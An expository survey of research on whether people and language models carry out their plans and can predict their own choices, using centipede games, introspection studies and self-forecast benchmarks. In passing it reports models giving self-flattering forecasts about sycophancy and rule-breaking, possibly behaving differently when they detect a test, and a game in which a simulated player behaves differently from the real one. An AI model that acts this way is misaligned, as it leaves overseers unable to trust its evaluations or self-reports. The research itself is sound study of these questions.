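Language models normally give every possible next word a probability above zero, but this is not enough to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to the correct next action in every round and never becomes more confident. It then gives a correct sequence of 100 actions a probability of only about 0.00003, and the probability of the whole correct sequence goes to zero as the game continues. The condition requires the model to learn from the history fast enough to prevent this.

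Kang argues that language models learn in this way based on research showing that they roughly follow Bayes' rule when they learn from examples in stable, repeated tasks. Kang does not assume exact best replies because some studies found that models' choices did not fit the probabilities they stated.

In the experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played five repeated games. The model chose a description of its opponent from a list it was given, and the procedure then simulated several replies and picked the most profitable one. When the prompt also told the model to expect a particular cooperative strategy, the pair kept to the cooperative path in at least 99.5 per cent of the late rounds, whereas the same model without the procedure never did. But the hypotheses came from the list, and the near-optimal planning came from the simulation. The experiments therefore show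 that one can build a system around a language model that behaves as the theory predicts, but they are much weaker evidence that models have these abilities by themselves. The scores also cover only actual play, so they cannot show whether the agents were right about replies they never saw.

Meulemans and colleagues give definitions and proofs, which they link to existing systems only by analogy. Like their agents, a language model trained on text predicts actions and observations together, and copies of one model really do have a common origin. But their ideal agent considers every computable universe, which no real system can do. They also point out that their agents choose by predicting what will happen next, whereas developers usually use the trained predictor only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever worked in the past. A model trained this way could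 predict itself well and still not use those predictions when it acts.

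## Whether people do what they said they would do

Experimenters can find out what people would do at points that play rarely reaches by making them decide in advance. Under the *strategy method*, participants choose a move for every situation that might come up, and the experimenter carries out the choices that apply. Under *direct response*, participants choose only when their turn comes. Someone who plans well and keeps to her plan should choose the same moves either way, so comparing the two methods tests whether plan and behaviour agree.

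The strategy method produces far more data than direct response. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, give the example of a game in which the first player could end the game with 550 points each or let the second player choose between two other divisions. Only five of 66 first players let the second player choose, so direct response would have produced five choices by second players instead of the 66 that the strategy method produced.

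However, the choices are binding, so they are instructions rather than self-forecasts. The sophisticated Ann of the chore example would use the strategy method to bind herself to the second week. Her advance choice would then differ from the one she would make on arrival, even though she had correctly forecast her choice on arrival.

### What else changes with the method

Emotion is the difference researchers mention most. A person who has just received an insulting offer may be angry, while a person filling in a form about possible offers probably isn't. Experimenters therefore call direct response "hot" and the strategy method "cold".

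The methods also direct attention differently. The economist Alvin Roth objected that people who must submit a whole strategy have to think about every information set, when they might otherwise concentrate on those that come up. The layout of the game can matter too. Brandts and Charness report that Schotter and colleagues showed people a simple two-stage game either as a table of strategies or as a tree of successive moves. When they saw the table, people were much more likely to make, or to fear, threats that nobody would have an interest in carrying out.

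People have less incentive to avoid a mistake when choosing in advance, because an advance choice counts only if play gets to that point. In the three-move centipede, Ann loses 1 by continuing at the third move. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of getting there, her expected loss from making the same mistake in advance is only 0.1. Suppose people choose the worse of two options with probability 1 / (1 + e^(3d)), where d is the expected loss. Ann then makes the mistake about 5 per cent of the time on arrival and about 43 per cent of the time in advance, even though her feelings and her understanding of the game are the same.

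A good design changes one of these things at a time. For example, comparing two versions of the strategy method that list the options differently shows the effect of the list alone, because people answer both in advance. To separate incentives from emotion, an experimenter would have to make the advance choice and the choice on arrival equally likely to count.

### Twenty-nine comparisons

Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of direct response and the strategy method. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine gave mixed results. This count is weaker evidence for consistency than it may seem, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. In an investment game by Meidinger and colleagues, 8 of 19 people cooperated under direct response and 5 of 19 under the strategy method, which could be a sizeable effect or chance.

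Games that involve emotions did not show differences significantly more often than other tasks, but punishment is an exception. In all five studies that allowed a comparison, people punished or rejected unfair treatment more under direct response. Brosig and colleagues let participants punish a selfish move at a small cost to themselves. Forty-two per cent did so under direct response, and nobody did under the strategy method. In an experiment by Oxoby and McLeish, one player proposed how to divide 10 units and the other could accept or reject the proposal. If it was rejected, both got nothing. Nobody accepted an offer of 2 units when it arrived, but 39 per cent of those who decided in advance were willing to. People seem either to underestimate how much they will want to retaliate or to care less about retaliating when the offence is hypothetical. Either way, someone who relied on the advance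 answers would make offers that real opponents reject.

Most of these experiments compare group averages, which can hide changes of mind in opposite directions. A few let the same person state a plan and then revise it:

| Experiment, as Brandts and Charness report it | How often people departed from the plan |
|---|---|
| Fong and colleagues: how much to return to someone who trusted you | 12 of 80 people, for a small fee |
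| Armantier: the lowest offer one would accept | 5.9 per cent of decisions |
| Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre: whether to insure one's earnings | 2 of 63 people |
| Offerman and colleagues: whether to cooperate with the next generation | 3 of 31 choices, or 8 of 30 after advice to punish defectors |

In the experiment by Fong and colleagues, half of those who changed their minds returned more than they had planned and half returned less, so comparing averages would have missed the changes. In the last experiment, participants who received the advice often adopted a strategy of answering any defection with defection, then relented when it required them to defect. A plan that someone else recommended may be easier to adopt than to carry out. The experiment also shows that people aren't always harsher than they planned to be.

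People mostly carry out a simple plan that they wrote down shortly before, for a situation they knew might arise. This gives some support for assuming consistency, but the experimental designs probably exaggerate how consistent people are. Brandts and Charness suggest that participants may simply dislike changing their minds, and that alone may make someone stick to an answer they have just written down. Ordinary plans are often vaguer and older, and nobody has asked people to write them down.

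### Centipede games played in advance and move by move

In the centipede game, people usually continue well past the first move, whichever method the experimenter uses. Researchers compare the two methods to see whether people stop at the same point under both.

In an early version of their 2012 paper, Kawagoe and Takizawa tried both methods with the same participants and detected no difference. They used one centipede game in which the total payoff grows and one in which it stays constant. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, suspect that participants repeated their choices because they played the same game under one method immediately after the other.

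García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games*, assigned different people to direct response and the strategy method. The methods gave different results in two of four games, and in both of these people stopped earlier under direct response. Each direct-response group, of about 40 to 45 pairs, played a single game ten times, while the strategy-method group played 16 different games once each. The paper's online supplement makes the result look less secure for the game with a growing total. The difference in that game is statistically significant in the first round (p = 0.02, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty if the methods were equivalent), but not when all ten rounds are pooled (p = 0.12). The difference in the constant-total game is significant in both analyses.

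García-Pola and colleagues used a short form of the strategy method, in which players choose where to stop, if at all. Each player has three turns, so there are four options. The full form also requires a choice at turns that the player's own earlier choices rule out, which gives eight combinations. The model of Hu and colleagues predicts different behaviour under the two forms, although standard theory treats them as equivalent. In the model, some players choose at random, and the others respond as well as they can to opponents they consider less sophisticated than themselves. If a player picks at random among the four options of the short form and has continued once, the probability of continuing again is two thirds. It is one half if the player chooses at random turn by turn or among the eight combinations. A player who responds to a random opponent should therefore continue for longer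 under the short form. The model predicts no difference between the full form and direct response.

Hu and colleagues had 192 people at two Californian universities play six centipede games of six moves each under all three procedures. The averages count a game that nobody stopped as ending at 7.

| Procedure | What the player does | Average end of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Direct response | Decides at each turn that comes | 3.859 |
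| Full strategy method | Decides in advance for all three turns | 3.861 |
| Short strategy method | Picks one of four stopping options in advance | 4.002 |

The average under the short form is significantly higher than the other two, but by only about 0.14 of a move, or 7 per cent of the standard deviation. When the options were laid out turn by turn, deciding in advance made practically no difference on average. At least some of the apparent gap between plans and choices on arrival may therefore come from how the options were listed. The gap need not involve inconsistency, since a player can carry out every plan faithfully and still plan differently because she expects her opponents to.

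There are two reasons for caution. First, in one of the constant-total games, people stopped significantly later under the full form than under direct response, which the model does not predict. Second, everybody played under direct response last, because that procedure reveals how each game ends. By then they had made choices for the same six games twice, so they may have repeated earlier answers or benefited from practice. Order is less of a problem when comparing the two advance forms, because half the sessions used each order.

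Hu and colleagues chose their payoffs by what they call an optimal design approach. They first ran a pilot with 16 people to estimate how sophisticated players are. They then calculated how large the effect of the short form should be for many possible payoffs, and from each of three families of centipede games they picked one with a large predicted effect and one with a small one. This let them test the predicted size of the effect, whereas ordinary payoffs would have let them test only its direction. The model got the size wrong. Compared with direct response, the short form delayed the end by 0.12 of a move in the games with a large predicted effect and by 0.17 in those with a small one. A version of the model in which everyone sometimes makes mistakes, especially mistakes that lose them little, fits better. When calibrated on the same pilot, it correctly identifies the two games with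 the largest effects. But Hu and colleagues tried this version after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

### Asking Bob again after Ann continues

People may keep to their plans and still not play as backward induction predicts, because of what they believe about each other. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, measured those beliefs at two points in a three-move centipede. The participants were 120 students in Pittsburgh, who played 15 rounds with changing partners. Half of them played this version:

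| Move | Player | Payoffs after "stop" (Ann, Bob) | After "continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann | 20, 10 | Bob moves |
| Second | Bob | 10, 40 | Ann moves again |
| Third | Ann | 40, 30 | the game ends with 25, 45 |

The other half played a version in which the payoffs always add up to 50. In both versions, Ann should continue at first if she thinks the probability that Bob will continue is above one third, and Bob should continue if he thinks the probability that Ann will continue again is above two thirds.

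Everybody chose their moves in advance. Ann then predicted Bob's choice. Bob spread 100 percentage points over six possibilities, each combining one of three plans for Ann (stop at once, continue then stop, or continue twice) with one of her two possible predictions about him. If Ann had continued, he learned this from the computer and spread 100 points again over the four remaining possibilities. More accurate forecasts earned more money. Bob's two answers give his beliefs at the start and after Ann's move, which together form a conditional belief system for this game, so Wang could check whether he *strongly* believed in her rationality or believed in it only at the start.

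Players in both roles usually chose the best action given their stated beliefs, at a rate not significantly below 80 per cent. Ann did so significantly more often in the constant-total version (p = 0.02), while the evidence of a difference for Bob is weaker (p = 0.09). Players' beliefs about each other fit the theory less well. Once Bob knew that Ann had continued, he seldom believed both that she was rational and that she considered him rational, as common strong belief in rationality would require. Following the theory's definition, Wang counts this belief only if Bob puts all 100 points on a single possibility, which is hard for a person with ordinary doubts to do. A Bob who put 95 points there would not qualify.

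Wang attributes the difference between the two versions to some players caring about the total payoff and others knowing this. Players who care about the total have a good reason to continue when it grows. But García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2019), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, compared explanations across many centipede games and found that unusual preferences played a negligible role.

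The design is better suited to studying beliefs than self-knowledge. Participants stated their beliefs after choosing, so some may have stated beliefs that justified their choice. Ann's third move was already fixed when play reached it, and nobody asked her to predict it.

### Bets on situations that may never arise

Wang learned Bob's second belief only when Ann had continued. To learn it in every round, an experimenter could offer Bob bets at the start on what Ann would do at the third move, and cancel them if she stops at once. But if Bob is certain that she will stop at once, he expects to win nothing from any of these bets. He then has no reason to choose carefully, and the experimenter learns nothing from his choice about what he would believe if she continued.

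Marciano Siniscalchi, who developed strong belief with Battigalli, has proposed a standard called structural rationality to deal with this problem. Roughly, a player choosing at the start still takes account of what she would believe at points she considers impossible, as if each had a tiny chance of being reached. Suppose that, once Ann had continued, Bob would think she would continue again with probability 0.7. He then prefers the bet on "continue" to an equal bet on "stop", because if Ann's first continuing has any tiny probability ε, the first bet is worth 0.7ε of the prize and the second 0.3ε. His advance choices can therefore reveal his beliefs at points that play never reaches, which gives the strategy method a theoretical justification.

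The proposal assumes that people break ties in this way, which ordinary maximisation of expected payoff does not require. An ε large enough to settle a choice in theory may be too small to make a tired participant think. Roth's objection also still applies, because choosing in advance differs from choosing on arrival. Bob's bet shows what he now thinks he would believe after a surprise. If he has only partial introspection, he may not know, and his actual reaction could differ.

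The theory is mainly about what a player does at a point that her own plan rules out, and this is the hardest behaviour to observe. Suppose Ann's instructions are "stop, then stop". To find out whether she would stop at the third move, the experimenter has to get her there. A computer could occasionally override her first choice, but then she has not departed from her plan, and if Bob knows about the computer, he learns nothing about her from the move. The experimenter could also lie to participants about earlier moves, but experimental economists forbid this. If Ann continues of her own accord, she has either made a mistake or changed her mind, so what she does next may not show what she would have done when she wrote the instructions.

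## Asking a language model what it would do, and running it to see

If Ann plans to stop at her first turn in the centipede game, an experimenter has no good way to find out what she would do at the third move. If a language model plays her part, the experimenter can write a prompt in which the game has reached the third move and see what the model chooses. They can also ask the model to predict its choice beforehand, then compare the prediction with the choice.

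A player can predict her own behaviour correctly without any special insight into herself. Anyone who sees that Ann gets 3 by stopping at the third move and 2 by continuing would guess that she stops, and Ann can make the same guess from the payoffs. Researchers therefore test for *privileged access*, which a model has if it predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider could. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) also takes the outsider's effort into account. It defines a model as introspecting only if the model's way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same effort. Someone who learns from a thermometer that he has a fever isn't introspecting, because anybody else could have read it.

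One test of this used *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged each other's.

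### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found evidence for privileged access in a different task. They described a prompt to a model and asked about some property of the answer it would give, such as whether a numerical answer would be even or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. At first, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

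Binder and colleagues compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model overall. In another experiment, they changed the behaviour of a model already trained to predict itself by fine-tuning it further, without including facts about the new behaviour, and its predictions shifted with its behaviour. Remembered facts would not explain this. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its answer internally and then report the property it was asked about. But the models could not predict properties of long answers such as stories, and the training did not help them with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

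*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) proposes another explanation for the 17 points. Llama and GPT-4o were made by different companies and trained on different data, so GPT-4o may predict Llama badly just because they differ. A better outsider would be a model nearly identical to the one it predicts. The study's 21 open models included versions of one model that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

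Song and colleagues took pairs of sentences, such as a grammatical one and an ungrammatical one, and compared which sentence a model gives the higher probability with which one it picks when asked about grammar. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should fit them better than they fit a nearly identical model's. They found no such advantage. How well one model's answers fitted another's probabilities depended only on how similar the two models were. The models mostly got the grammar right by both measures, but the measures agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

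This doesn't refute the earlier result, since the task was different and nobody had trained these models to predict themselves. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that the conclusion rests on failing to find an effect, and a small advantage over a near twin would be easy to miss. The near twin is also a demanding standard for practical purposes. If Ann's twin can predict her as well as she can predict herself, she has no private source of information, but Bob may still learn something by asking her when the twin is unavailable.

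Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) make the most recent claim in favour of privileged access in *Me, Myself, and π*. They did not train their models to predict themselves. Their tasks include predicting a particular word among the first ten of an answer, and recognising which of five versions of a question led to a given answer. On average, models scored higher about themselves than other models scored about them (p = 0.021). But the other models were neither closely similar to the target nor trained on examples of its behaviour. A model asked for the third word of its answer can give the word it is inclined to write, while another model can only give the word it would be inclined to write itself, which will often be wrong because the two write differently.

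Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its forecasts were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers to the same dilemma were. This comparison doesn't include an outsider's forecasts, and asking for a forecast may simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fits that explanation. That model drew on the text of the dilemma more broadly when forecasting than when answering directly, which they liken to what happens when a model reasons.

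A model might also have access to its present state and still be unable to forecast its behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's processing during an unrelated conversation. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the addition and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. The models were reporting on their state at that moment, whereas Ann's forecast for the third move concerns a state she is not in.

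### Predicting a general tendency

Bob often needs to know something broader than Ann's next word, such as how easily she gives way under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested forecasts of this kind with nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking an employer's rules. They used six small and medium-sized models and three large ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the large models both with and without reasoning.

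Each evaluation has many conditions. In the one on sycophancy, the conditions are academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often the model gives up a correct answer in each subject when the user objects. The model then predicts this rate for every subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if the predictions don't help identify which conditions are riskier. Blandfort and Pawar chose the wording of their questions using one part of the data and scored the predictions only once, on another part.

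| Information available | Forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model's, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model's, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model's, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other conditions | Another model's, about this one | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model's, about itself | 0.24 |
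| The exact test questions | The model's, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The average of other models' forecasts about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | The average of that behaviour | 0.53 |

A model that had only a description of the situation could predict almost nothing about its own behaviour. Its forecasts improved when it saw the exact questions, but a correlation of 0.24 still accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in its behaviour. Its forecasts did at least as well when the same question was about AI agents in general (0.28), though the difference could be due to chance. The comparison with 0.35 is slightly unfair, because averaging several forecasts removes some of their random error. Blandfort and Pawar also made a more direct comparison that avoids this problem, between each model's forecasts about itself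 and every model's behaviour. The forecasts matched the model's own behaviour only marginally better than that of the other models (0.27 against 0.25).

In some of the evaluations, the models have few individual traits to know about. Only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in how well models answer knowledge questions is specific to one model, since they mostly do badly on the same subjects. For agents that have to follow a policy over a long task, the figure is about 97 per cent, but these tasks are hard to forecast because the model sees only how the task begins. In the evaluation of demographic bias, much of the variation is individual and the model sees everything relevant, yet it scored 0.26 whether the question was about itself or about AI agents in general.

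There is some sign that the forecasts contain information specific to the model. After allowing for what other models do, forecasts based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour. This could be self-knowledge, or the forecasts may draw on something in the questions that the other models' average behaviour does not reflect.

Naming the model in the question made its answer clearly more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject. On knowledge questions, where a high score is good, models predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so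 it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned. If the bias is real, someone who relies on a model's predictions about itself will tend to make the "change of heart" error from the concert game, expecting good behaviour that does not follow.

The large models did not clearly do better than the small ones. Their forecasts from a description scored 0.02 higher, but the uncertainty range is −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

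Fine-tuning helped only in part. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, which improved forecasts of the kind they had practised but not of other kinds. The training also changed the behaviour. If a model learns to predict that it gives way 40 per cent of the time, but the training lowers the true rate to 25 per cent, its forecast matches only its behaviour before training. Researchers would have to measure and train again until the forecast and the behaviour agreed.

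This may explain why Binder and colleagues' training worked better. A model computes a single answer when it reads the prompt, so training can teach it to report a property of that answer. How often it gives way across hundreds of conversations is not present in any one computation. Blandfort and Pawar offer this interpretation but haven't tested it directly.

### Questionnaires

Two other studies from 2026 asked models to describe themselves in questionnaires, and at first sight their results disagree. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed models on 86 everyday tasks and recorded 23 habits, such as whether they ask the user questions before answering. Fourteen models then chose the description that best fitted their usual behaviour. Their choices matched their most common behaviour on 50.9 per cent of the habits, compared with 33.3 per cent expected from random choice.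 Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 34.8 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest, at 69.6 per cent.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found almost no relation between how models described themselves and how people rated their behaviour. The 25 models rated themselves on 300 statements about language model behaviour, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and 151 people rated samples of the models' answers. The average correlation across five traits was 0.09. It ranged from −0.14 for caution to 0.40 for wordiness, though with only 25 models even the latter could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

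The two results are compatible if models can predict what assistants usually do but little about how they themselves differ from other assistants. A model that simply described a typical assistant would often be right about itself on the AGENTHABIT questionnaire, but this would not help in the other study, which compares models with one another. The AGENTHABIT study can't settle whether this explanation is right, because it has no forecast about assistants in general to compare with the models' answers about themselves. It does show that the models had distinctive habits, since a profile from a tenth of the tasks identified the right model about 80 per cent of the time.

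Contreras also compared the self-ratings with ratings by other language models, which researchers often use in place of human judges. For how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the other models' ratings and only 0.18 with people's. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). But if it holds up, researchers who check a model's account of itself against another model's opinion could find the account accurate when people would not.

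### Choice probabilities at every turn

If Ann is a language model, Bob can put a copy of her at the third move and see what it does, instead of asking her what she would do. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) did this with a six-move centipede game. Whoever stops takes three quarters of a total that starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn, so the first player can take 30 and leave 10, and the second can take 60 and leave 20. If nobody stops, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other.

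The researchers wrote a separate prompt for each of the six turns and gave all six prompts to each of eight models. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so they could read off the probability of the word for "stop" instead of collecting many choices. This resembles the strategy method used with people, except that it gives a probability for each turn and the model doesn't have to consider the whole game at once.

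Ordinary play would rarely show what a model does at later turns. A model that plays both sides and stops with probability 0.99 at each of the first two turns reaches the third in one game out of 10,000. A prompt can start the model at the third turn, which makes its choice there as easy to observe as its choice at the first. Prompting the model at every turn gives a complete strategy in the formal sense.

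GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B were almost certain to stop at most turns, consistent with backward induction. GPT-5.1 continued at every turn in the version with equal shares. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, was certain to stop from the third turn on. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 Mini were less likely to stop at the fourth turn than at the turns around it, which a player using backward induction would have no reason to do.

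Bob should be careful about assuming that these strategies came from reasoning. Saponara and colleagues switched the models' reasoning off, and GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3.5 9B passed a comprehension test on the game less than 23 per cent of the time. Two of these three are among the models that came closest to backward induction.

The same study gives another example of stated preferences that do not predict play. The models completed a standard task of dividing points between themselves and someone else. Their generosity had no detectable relation to when they stopped in the centipede game, and their answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options. But when a prompt gave a model a person's choices in this task and told it to act accordingly, more generous profiles usually made it less likely to stop. So the models could work out how a person with given preferences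 would play.

### Asking a copy that knows less

A model can also run a copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) studies decisions that people ought to make without certain information, such as whether to approve a loan without considering the applicant's race or gender. People who already have the information must work out what they would have decided without it, which they find hard and tend to misjudge.

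Christian and Mazor gave 65 such decisions to Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, each in eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and in one version that mentioned neither. The answer to that last version, the blinded answer, shows what the model decides without information about race or gender. The table gives the average distance between the blinded answer and the answers to the other versions, measured in log-odds. A distance of 1.34 would move the probability of "yes" from 50 to 79 per cent, and 5.46 would move it to 99.6 per cent.

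| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only a later version that leaves them out | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking directly for the counterfactual answer moved them furthest. The instructions did help fairness somewhat, by partly reducing the average differences between groups. In the last row, the model had the blinded text in front of it but had seen the full version earlier in the conversation, and it still could not answer as it would have with the blinded text alone.

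The researchers then let each model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply. When told to answer as if they did not know, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 35 per cent of cases and Qwen in 8 per cent. Their prompts were often faulty. Many still revealed the person's gender through a pronoun, and some left out the question, as if the copy could see the conversation. To find out what the models would do with a proper answer, Christian and Mazor supplied one from a correctly blinded copy. Both models mostly adopted it, and their decisions came closer to the blinded decisions than with any other method.

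In a second experiment, the user described a dispute with another person and asked which of them was right. The blinded copy did not know which of the two was the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict in 83 per cent of cases when the verdict favoured the user, and in 76 per cent when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes favour the user knowingly. A more modest interpretation also fits the figures, that the rest of the conversation still biased the model towards the user after it had read the verdict.

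Running a copy doesn't count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition, because anyone with access to the model could do it just as easily. This hardly matters to a player who wants to know her own behaviour, because running the copy gives her a correct answer to a question she could not answer by thinking about it.

### What a run leaves open

A copy's choice at the third move is evidence of what the original would do there only if the prompt matches the situation. Saponara and colleagues' prompt for the fifth turn stated that the model had continued at its first and third turns, which a model that nearly always stops would hardly ever do. The model may then respond as if it were playing a cooperative character, or as if it had made two mistakes. By writing the prompt, the experimenter makes the choice among possible worlds that troubled Bonanno, and a different prompt might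 produce a different move.

In principle, the experimenter can do better by reproducing the history word for word. A standard language model computes each next word from the text so far, so a copy given exactly the same text and settings is in the same position as the original. A summary of earlier moves leaves things out, including any reasoning the model wrote when it made them. Reproducing the text is simple if the model has actually reached that point. Otherwise, somebody has to invent the missing reasoning, and what they write may determine what the model does next.

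One of Lindsey's experiments bears on how a model treats such an invented past. He inserted an out-of-place word into Claude Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the word's concept to the model's internal activity at an earlier point, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable, but the result suggests that a model may treat an improbable move in its own record as a slip. It would presumably do the same if it had made the move itself through an unlikely random choice, because it would have the same text in front of it.

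If Bob doesn't know the exact situation in advance, he can only run a copy in similar situations, which may be less informative than asking the model. Blandfort and Pawar had a model invent scenarios from the description of each evaluation, measured how the target model behaved in them, and used the results as forecasts. The average correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.24 when they showed the target model the exact questions and asked what it would do. Basing the invented scenarios on the real questions did not help (0.11). The method worked well only for an evaluation of harmful behaviour by agents, where the correlation was 0.56.

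Chance is easier to deal with. A model that picks its words at random may stop in one run and continue in the next, so if Bob can't read off the probabilities, he has to repeat the run to estimate them. In the three-move centipede, his threshold for q, the probability that Ann will continue again, is one third. If q were exactly that, he would see eight stops in a row less than 4 per cent of the time, so eight are enough for him to stop the game with some confidence. Rare behaviour takes far more runs to rule out. To be 95 per cent sure that a model does something in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, he would need about 300 runs in which it never happens.

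Running the model more times does not help if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose Ann continues at the third move in 10 per cent of tests but in half of real games. Bob measures 10 per cent and stops, which gives him 2, although continuing would give him 2.5 on average. Blandfort and Pawar concede that their method can't detect such a difference. In their tests of agents, several of the large models almost never misbehaved, either because they are well behaved or because they detected that they were being tested.

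### When one player can run another

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which one player can pay to simulate another by running a copy, and so learn what that player will do in the actual game. They compare this to credible commitment, in which a player benefits from binding herself in advance, except that here another player decides whether to pay to make that possible. It also resembles games in which players submit programs that can read each other's code, except that only one program can read the other's, and it has to pay to do so. They expect simulation to be useful where people need to trust each other before they can cooperate.

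Bob needs this kind of trust in the three-move centipede. Suppose he can pay c at his turn to learn Ann's choice at the third move. If she is going to continue, he continues and gets 4, and otherwise he stops and gets 2. Simulating is therefore worth

4q + 2(1 − q) − c = 2 + 2q − c.

Stopping is worth 2, and he prefers looking to stopping if c is below 2q. Continuing without looking is worth 1 + 3q, and he prefers looking to that if c is below 1 − q. The highest c he would accept is two thirds, when q is one third and stopping and continuing without looking are worth the same to him. If he is nearly sure what Ann will do, he would accept only a very small c.

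The possibility of simulation also affects what Ann should do. If Bob always simulates her, continuing at the first move gets her 2 if she would continue at the third move and nothing if she would stop there, while stopping at once gets her 1. But if she were certain to continue at the third move, Bob would not simulate her, and she could then get 3 by stopping there. If simulating lowers Bob's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which Ann always continues at the first move and continues at the third with probability 0.9. Bob simulates her one third of the time and otherwise continues without simulating her. Ann gets 2 on average and Bob gets 3.7, compared with 1 and 0 under backward induction. That outcome is still an equilibrium too, because if Ann is certain to stop at the third move, Bob has no reason to simulate her.

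This arrangement works only if the simulation shows the move Ann will actually make. If she is a language model that makes a fresh random choice each time, a copy shows only what she might do. In this equilibrium Bob already knows that she continues with probability 0.9, so he learns nothing from the copy and will not pay for it. Ann then has no reason to continue at the third move. Giving the copy and the original the same random numbers could avoid this, because they would then make the same choice.

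Ann must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game, because at the third move she still does better by stopping. If she can recognise a simulation, she will continue in it and stop in the real game. Bob, who paid for the simulation and expects 4 because he saw her continue, will then get 1 minus the cost.

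## Whether language models act on their beliefs and plans

Running a language model at the third move of the centipede game shows what it does there, but not whether the move follows from a plan or from what the model believes about the other player. The theorems on rationalizability assume that players choose best replies to their beliefs, take their own later moves into account, carry out their plans, and change their beliefs in an orderly way. Researchers have tested several of these assumptions on language models, mostly in other games or tasks, and a model can meet one of them while failing another.

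### Best replies to one's own beliefs

An experimenter must find out what a model believes before checking whether it replies well to those beliefs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) asked three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) what they believed. They also trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a hidden fact about the game from a model's internal activity just before it answers. In their main game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The payoffs are random numbers that the model can see. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds.

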